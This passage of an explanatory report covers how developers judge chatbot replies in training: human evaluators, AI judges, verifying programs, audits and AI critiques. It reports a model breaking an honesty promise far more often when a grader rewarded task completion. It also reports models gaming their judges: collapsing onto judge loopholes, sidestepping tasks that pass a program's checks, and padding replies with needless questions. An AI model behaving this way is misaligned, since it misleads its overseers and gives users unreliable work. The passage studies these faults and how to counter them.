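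In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
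|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version became more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. None of the documents made it more dishonest than before, since 87% is close to its original rate. Its honesty was therefore easy to obtain, but it depended on the grader's supposed preference, even when the developer wanted something else.

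Training on invented documents sometimes made a model produce garbled text, which the researchers discarded, and in some tests the models seldom recalled the invented facts. The tests also covered only programming, where models get a lot of automatic grading. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained on human feedback might be most sensitive to what is rewarded in conversation, but they did not test this. If it is, its good behaviour in front of evaluators would be weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is judging.

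### Showing evaluators what happened

One remedy is to show evaluators more, since the problem starts with what they cannot see. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users saw the chatbot's message but not the failed attempt behind it, just as Kongsilp's simulated customers could not see the database. If a record of the attempt appeared beside the message, a false confirmation would be obvious, and users would reward it only by mistake. The record has to come from the booking software, because if the chatbot wrote it, training could shape the record to win approval too.

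Neither study tested this remedy, and the experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that it has limits. Their programmers could read and run all of the code, but they could not work through it in ten minutes and approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Showing hidden actions should therefore work best for facts that a person can check quickly, such as whether a booking exists. To judge a long program or a legal argument, evaluators also need time, expertise or help, possibly from AI critics.

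In 2025, researchers proposed another remedy, called hindsight feedback, in which people judge a reply only once they know its consequences. A tenant who loses a dispute after following confident but wrong advice will probably rate that advice differently from one who has just read it.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose that hindsight cuts approval of the confident, wrong reply from 80% to 30%, and of the reply with the invented law from 90% to 10%, while approval of the other two stays the same. Hard training would then produce the careful reply more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 14% before. But some tenants will never learn that the advice was wrong. If only a third find out and the rest keep their first opinion, training still produces the careful reply 88% of the time. If only one in ten finds out, that drops to 36%, and most replies again give wrong advice.

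The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied are the closest thing to a real test of hindsight feedback, although nobody designed them as one. Ratings were lower when people felt regret, as we would expect if hindsight improves feedback, but not when people had adopted a false belief. Waiting longer to collect ratings would help people with false beliefs only if something corrected those beliefs in the meantime.

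Rating advice too soon after acting on it can also make things worse. In the setting about risky choices, the simulated users rated the chatbot well because the harmful choice was enjoyable at first and they gave their ratings before the harm appeared. Waiting for the outcome can mislead too, since people sometimes lose in court after good legal advice and win after bad advice. This luck averages out over enough cases, but each case may take weeks, and by then the policy being trained has changed.

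A developer could avoid the wait by showing evaluators a simulated outcome, such as a likely ruling on the deposit, but their judgement would then depend on the simulation. If the model that gave the advice also predicts the outcome, it may repeat its mistake about the law, and evaluators will see the wrong advice succeed in the simulation.

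## People compared and combined with automated judges

A developer who worries about what human evaluators miss can use software for some or all of the judging. The software is either a language model prompted to grade replies, often called an AI judge, or a program that checks answers, such as a test suite.

### Three kinds of judge

| | People | AI judges | Verifying programs |
|---|---|---|---|
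| Cost per verdict | About 40 cents for 30 seconds, over $8 for ten minutes | Under a cent to about 30 cents | Usually a fraction of a cent |
| Speed | Seconds to hours | Seconds | Milliseconds to minutes |
| Consistency | Differ from each other and from themselves | Steady, but sensitive to wording and order | Nearly always the same verdict |
| What they can check | Tone, usefulness, and facts they have time to look up | Anything in the text, less reliably when it is long | Only what someone has written a test for |
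| What fools them | Confidence, polish, agreement | Length, order, stock phrases | Answers that pass the test without doing the task |
| Whose values they carry | Their own and the guidelines' | The prompt writer's and the model developer's | The test writer's |

The human costs assume $50 an hour. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) lists the September price of two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, an AI judge that reads 3,000 tokens of conversation and writes a 500-token verdict costs 5.5 cents. If it first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the verdict costs about 30 cents, not much less than the cost of a quick glance by a person. Lambert's estimate of under a cent must assume a cheaper model. The 100,000 GPT-4 verdicts used in *JudgeLM* (2023) cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each, so the price of a short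 verdict from one of the best models has hardly changed since then, although the models are much better.

The saving in time is larger. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study of clinical documents in which an AI judge took 96% less time than human experts. At that rate, a review that takes a person ten minutes would take the AI judge 24 seconds, and a developer can run thousands of reviews at once.

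Human panels are also hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026) had experts judge answers to executives' decision problems. It notes that a second panel would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models means finding the same busy experts again. People can still agree fairly well, even on emotional subjects. In *HEART* (2026), 15 people judged each pair of replies in emotional support conversations, and their kappa was 0.673.

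Programs are the most reliable judges of the few things they can check, but a model can pass a program's test while ignoring the request behind it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained its first open-weight model, Beam, to follow instructions such as word limits. When only a program checked the limits, Beam learned to avoid the actual task. The company then rewarded a reply only if it passed the program's check and an AI judge found that it answered the user. AI judges become less reliable as the text grows, so for questions about very long documents, the company built the documents from database records, which let a program look up the right answer.

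### From AI feedback to calibrated judges

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on the verdicts of an AI judge. Anthropic introduced it in 2022 with *Constitutional AI*, in which people still judged which replies were more helpful, while a language model used written principles to judge which were less harmful. In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one policy on people's comparisons of summaries and another on a model's. People preferred the policy trained on human comparisons to one trained only by imitation 73% of the time, and preferred the policy trained on AI comparisons to the imitation policy 71% of the time. They showed no preference between the human-feedback and AI-feedback policies.

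*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) set out the now standard forms of AI judging, in which a model either compares two answers or scores one. In that study, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, according to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026).

Agreement between people and AI judges on conversation is not obviously higher in 2026. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared the final answers of 96 pairs of conversations and called 39 pairs equally good. Their choice matched an AI judge's ranking in 41 of the other 57, or 72%, with a margin of error from 59% to 82%. That is within the range of agreement between human evaluators.

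Reflection AI gives the most detailed recent account of AI feedback for open-ended conversation. Every two weeks, it collected new human judgements of replies to 200–300 prompts. Some replies came from the latest versions of its model and some from competitors' models. Five people judged each pair of replies, overall and on nine attributes such as correctness, tone and focus, and the company averaged the three judgements that agreed most. It then tried many wordings of the instructions for an AI judge and kept those that led the judge to agree most closely with the human verdicts.

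During training, an AI judge compared each new reply with a fixed reply to the same prompt and rated it on five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better. Scoring each reply on its own worked less well, because the scores for a group of replies bunched into about a quarter of the scale. The strength of the fixed replies also mattered, because against weak ones the model being trained won nearly every comparison from the start and had nothing to learn.

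The first version of this training improved the model for a while, then collapsed as the model exploited the judge. The second levelled off early. The third, which used a stronger judge and closed known loopholes, kept improving. The company's automated contests predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM-5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human evaluators preferred Beam in 56.3%.

The match is this close partly by luck. With 300 comparisons, chance alone typically moves a measured win rate by about three points. The judge could also have reached the same total by wrongly favouring Beam in some conversations and GLM-5.2 in as many others. Still, the judge had held up in repeated checks against people, and its prediction was accurate for a model trained extensively to score well with a closely related judge. That is better evidence than agreement on a fixed set of old replies.

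### Why agreement cannot show that a judge is better than people

Developers usually test an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Reflection AI reports that its judge matched the human labels more closely than the human evaluators matched each other. This doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is better than a person.

The conclusion would follow if evaluators made only independent slips, but it fails when they share a bias. Suppose evaluators compare 100 pairs of replies, and in 15 of them the worse reply looks better to everyone because it states an error confidently. Each evaluator also slips at random 10% of the time. The table shows how three judges would score against the truth and against one evaluator's verdicts.

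| Judge | Correct | Agrees with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A second evaluator | 78% | 82% |
| An AI judge with the same bias and no slips | 85% | 90% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 78% |

The perfect judge ranks last on agreement because it disagrees with the evaluator on almost all the pairs where confidence misled people, and the test counts each disagreement as a mistake. Anyone choosing a judge by agreement would therefore pick the AI judge that reproduces the bias. Agreement between several AI judges is no safer a test. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such judges often agree because they rely on the same superficial cues.

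To show that an automated judge is better than people, a developer needs a standard that doesn't come from the same kind of judgement, such as a known answer, a later outcome or a much more careful review. Such a standard may not exist for taste in conversation. Lin and colleagues at Amap, Alibaba's mapping company, had experts rate how human-like replies sounded, and the experts were unanimous on only about half. They require an AI judge to match people where people agree, and otherwise only to give a verdict that an expert would, on reflection, find reasonable.

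### Choosing between research proposals

The difficulty is acute in work that only a few specialists can judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores, spending about ten minutes per proposal in all.

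The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. Nearly all the other models, including very capable ones such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within the range expected from guessing. The team estimated the figure for people at 77% by comparing the researcher's choice on each pair with scores from the two researchers who had read the same proposals but had not taken part in that discussion.

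*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, which Sarah Wang published in November 2026, gives results for newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Greater general ability had evidently not made the models agree more with these researchers, although the scores have a margin of error of about ten points either way because they are based on so few pairs.

The human figure makes people look somewhat better than they are, because it covers only pairs that someone found clear-cut. Across all the researchers' preferences between proposals answering the same question, Baig and colleagues found 53% agreement with outsiders before discussion and 49% afterwards, which is no better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* had allowed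 people to confer but not models. One of the researchers accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

Some of the models' failures came from dwelling on how well a proposal answered its original question, which judges had been instructed not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When the team hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

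TASTE measures agreement, so it cannot show whether the researchers or the models pick the more fruitful projects. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a related skill, designing experiments, and scored it by results. Models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt with less than half the compute, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. This task differs from ranking untested proposals because participants could learn from each result before designing the next experiment. Still, the finding fits the argument about agreement, since models can beat experts on measured outcomes and still fail to predict experts' opinions of untested proposals.

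### The faults of AI judges

AI judges share several human weaknesses, often in a stronger form. Like people, they tend to prefer longer replies. To counteract this, Reflection AI reduced the reward with each extra stretch of text.

The order in which replies are shown affects both human and AI judges. In Baig and colleagues' tests, swapping two proposals changed the probability that a model assigned to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The human evaluators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* leaned only slightly towards the second reply. The usual correction for AI judges is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judgements. Reflection AI instead kept the order fixed for every reply to the same prompt. If the judge favours whatever comes first, all those replies gain equally, and the gain disappears when the training algorithm subtracts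 the group's average score.

AI judges also have faults that people mostly lack. They prefer their own style, which is dangerous when a company's model judges its successor's replies. They can also give high scores to trivial text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that AI judges checking answers against a solution often accepted replies consisting only of a colon or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which an attentive person would reject. A policy in training writes millions of replies, so it has many chances to produce such a phrase, and the judge will reward it every time.

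Beam's training produced a milder case. The model had learned to ask follow-up questions by practising with simulated customers, and it began asking them when they weren't needed. Reflection AI added two more AI graders. One penalised padding, including needless questions and assurances that the reply was good, and the other penalised replies that withheld an answer. The company set each penalty's weight by how often people agreed that the fault was there.

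*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists two more faults of automated judges, sensitivity to the wording of their instructions and gaps in their knowledge. Fine scales can also give a false impression of precision. In a test that *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but a comparison with human scores showed that it could distinguish only three levels of quality.

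Human errors vary from person to person, while an AI judge makes the same error everywhere. This consistency makes its errors easier to find and correct, but also easier for a policy to exploit. A trick that fools one human evaluator in a hundred gets little reward, whereas one that fools the only judge can come to dominate the policy's behavior.

### Sending each item to a suitable judge

Since people and AI judges fail on different items, a developer can try to give each item to whichever is more likely to be right. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a version in which one model labels every item and a second model estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then check the labels most likely to be wrong until the budget for human work runs out.

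Suppose people charge $1 per comparison and an AI judge costs 5.5 cents. If the judge labels 10,000 comparisons and people redo the least certain fifth, the total is $2,550, compared with $10,000 for people alone. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites savings of 50–96% from an early system of this kind. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* cites a more cautious estimate for software engineering, that models can replace 9–33% of the human work without significantly changing how well the labels agree. *HyPAC* (2026) divides the work so that the error rate stays under a chosen limit with high probability.

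When people see only the comparisons an AI judge is unsure about, they miss its confident mistakes. For example, if the judge is wrongly sure that the longer of two replies is better, the comparison never reaches a person. Sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts as well would expose the problem. Low confidence can also be a poor reason to consult an expert, because the judge may be uncertain where people disagree about taste, and one more opinion will not settle that.

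In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the mixture of human and AI labels that would produce the best reward model, rather than for labels that seemed doubtful. They tried many mixtures, using 10,000 comparisons that both people and a language model had judged. They then trained a model to predict how good a reward model each mixture would produce, and used the predictions to decide which comparisons to send to people. The chosen mixture worked better than human or AI labels alone. Human judgement helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

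### People write the criteria, models apply them

Specialists can also write a rubric for an AI judge to apply to every answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses this method to test models on long scientific tasks.

People often can't state their criteria, though, even when they judge consistently. Lin and colleagues therefore have models extract a rubric from 50 conversations that people have already rated. A model identifies why people preferred certain replies, then lists faults that ruin a reply, such as invented facts, separately from 15 to 25 qualities that an AI judge can score from 1 to 5. The judge applies this draft rubric to the rated conversations. Wherever its ratings differ from unanimous human ratings, a model looks for the flaw in the rubric and rewrites that part. This repeats until agreement reaches 90% on the ruinous faults and 85% on the scored qualities.

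To keep the rubric from becoming a list of special cases, each change must fix disagreements besides the one that prompted it, and every addition requires a deletion. The criteria start from people's judgements, but a developer can read and correct them, which isn't possible with the numbers inside a reward model.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) skips the extraction step and gives AI judges nearly the same written guidelines as its human evaluators, plus up to eight similar comparisons with their verdicts.

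How the judge uses a rubric makes a large difference. For some of Beam's training, outside suppliers wrote prompts with an average of about 22 criteria each, and a reply earned a reward only if it met all of them. Reflection AI found that this all-or-nothing scoring was better than partial marks at teaching the model to complete whole tasks. However, it requires a very accurate judge. If the judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a flawless reply passes all 22 only 32% of the time. Raising the judge's accuracy on each criterion to 99% increases that to 80%.

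Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* casts doubt on scoring answers by rubric. The company, which sells training data, compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison on answers with an intended order of quality. Pairwise comparisons correlated with that order at 0.908, while rubric scores correlated at only 0.150 and took more than twice as long to collect. The same was true of both human and AI graders. Beam's experience suggests that the problem is scoring each answer alone more than using written criteria, because its judge did well when it compared two replies using a rubric of nine attributes.

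### People audit a sample

An audit leaves nearly all the judging to a machine and uses people to measure its mistakes. Suppose an AI judge approves 60% of a chatbot's answers about tenancy law. Lawyers check a random sample and find that the judge approves 90% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones. If p is the judge's approval rate, t its approval rate for good answers and f its approval rate for bad ones, the true share of good answers is

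(p − f) / (t − f) = (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 25%

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* applies this principle in a more general method that allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of answer. The method corrects averages but cannot identify which approved answers were bad, so it improves a developer's measurements without correcting the rewards.

An old audit can also mislead. Suppose training makes the chatbot's bad answers more persuasive without making any answer better, so that the judge now approves 70% of the bad ones. Its overall approval rate rises to 75%. If the developer applied the correction from the old audit, they would conclude that 62.5% of answers are good, when the true share is still 25%.

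Reflection AI renewed its human labels every two weeks for this reason. The criteria also changed in importance. With early, weak versions of Beam, people cared most about whether a reply covered everything in the request, but with later versions they cared more about whether it stayed on the point. If each prompt supplied one pair, a round needed 1,000 to 1,500 individual verdicts, far fewer than the number of replies a training run generates.

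Careful sampling can reduce the amount of labeling people need to do. *Metric Match* (2026) uses scores from several other models to choose which texts people should label, so that a small sample gives a good estimate of how closely a judge tracks human scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the model under test is as good as its judge, combining an AI judge with a human sample can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

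### AI critiques for evaluators

People can make the final judgment and use a model to find what they would otherwise miss. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, pointed out possible bugs in code written by ChatGPT. People had planted errors in some of its training code, so OpenAI knew what a good critique should find. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

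A critique is useful when checking it is easier than finding the fault without it. In the tenancy example, an evaluator with ten minutes may not notice that a cited law is invented, but can look it up in one minute once a critic has questioned it. If checking the critique takes as long as finding the fault, the evaluator has to trust the critic, and the verdict is no longer independent.

That kind of trust is common. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites research in which people who saw a model's suggested label tended to defer to it and became more confident in their answers, but worked no faster. It proposes showing people two conflicting outputs instead, so that they can't just accept what they see. A chatbot developer could similarly have one model argue for each reply, but evaluators handle persuasive arguments for wrong answers badly.

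In a related approach, an AI judge gathers evidence before giving its verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that base their verdicts on explicit checks, rather than only on the text and context they were given. Such a judge might run a program or confirm that a booking exists, and show evaluators the result.

### What developers disclose

Reflection AI discloses more than most developers. In 2026 it described regular human audits, AI judges with written criteria, rubrics from outside suppliers, and programs paired with judges. It did not mention routing between judges or AI critiques for evaluators in its account of training for helpfulness. Earlier, DeepSeek disclosed that one of its own models had judged the pairs used to train its helpfulness reward model, and Cursor disclosed that it uses its users' reactions to train Composer.

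Outsiders have little to check such accounts against. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many teams starting out use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human judgements. Besides judging replies, people now mostly supply training prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do.
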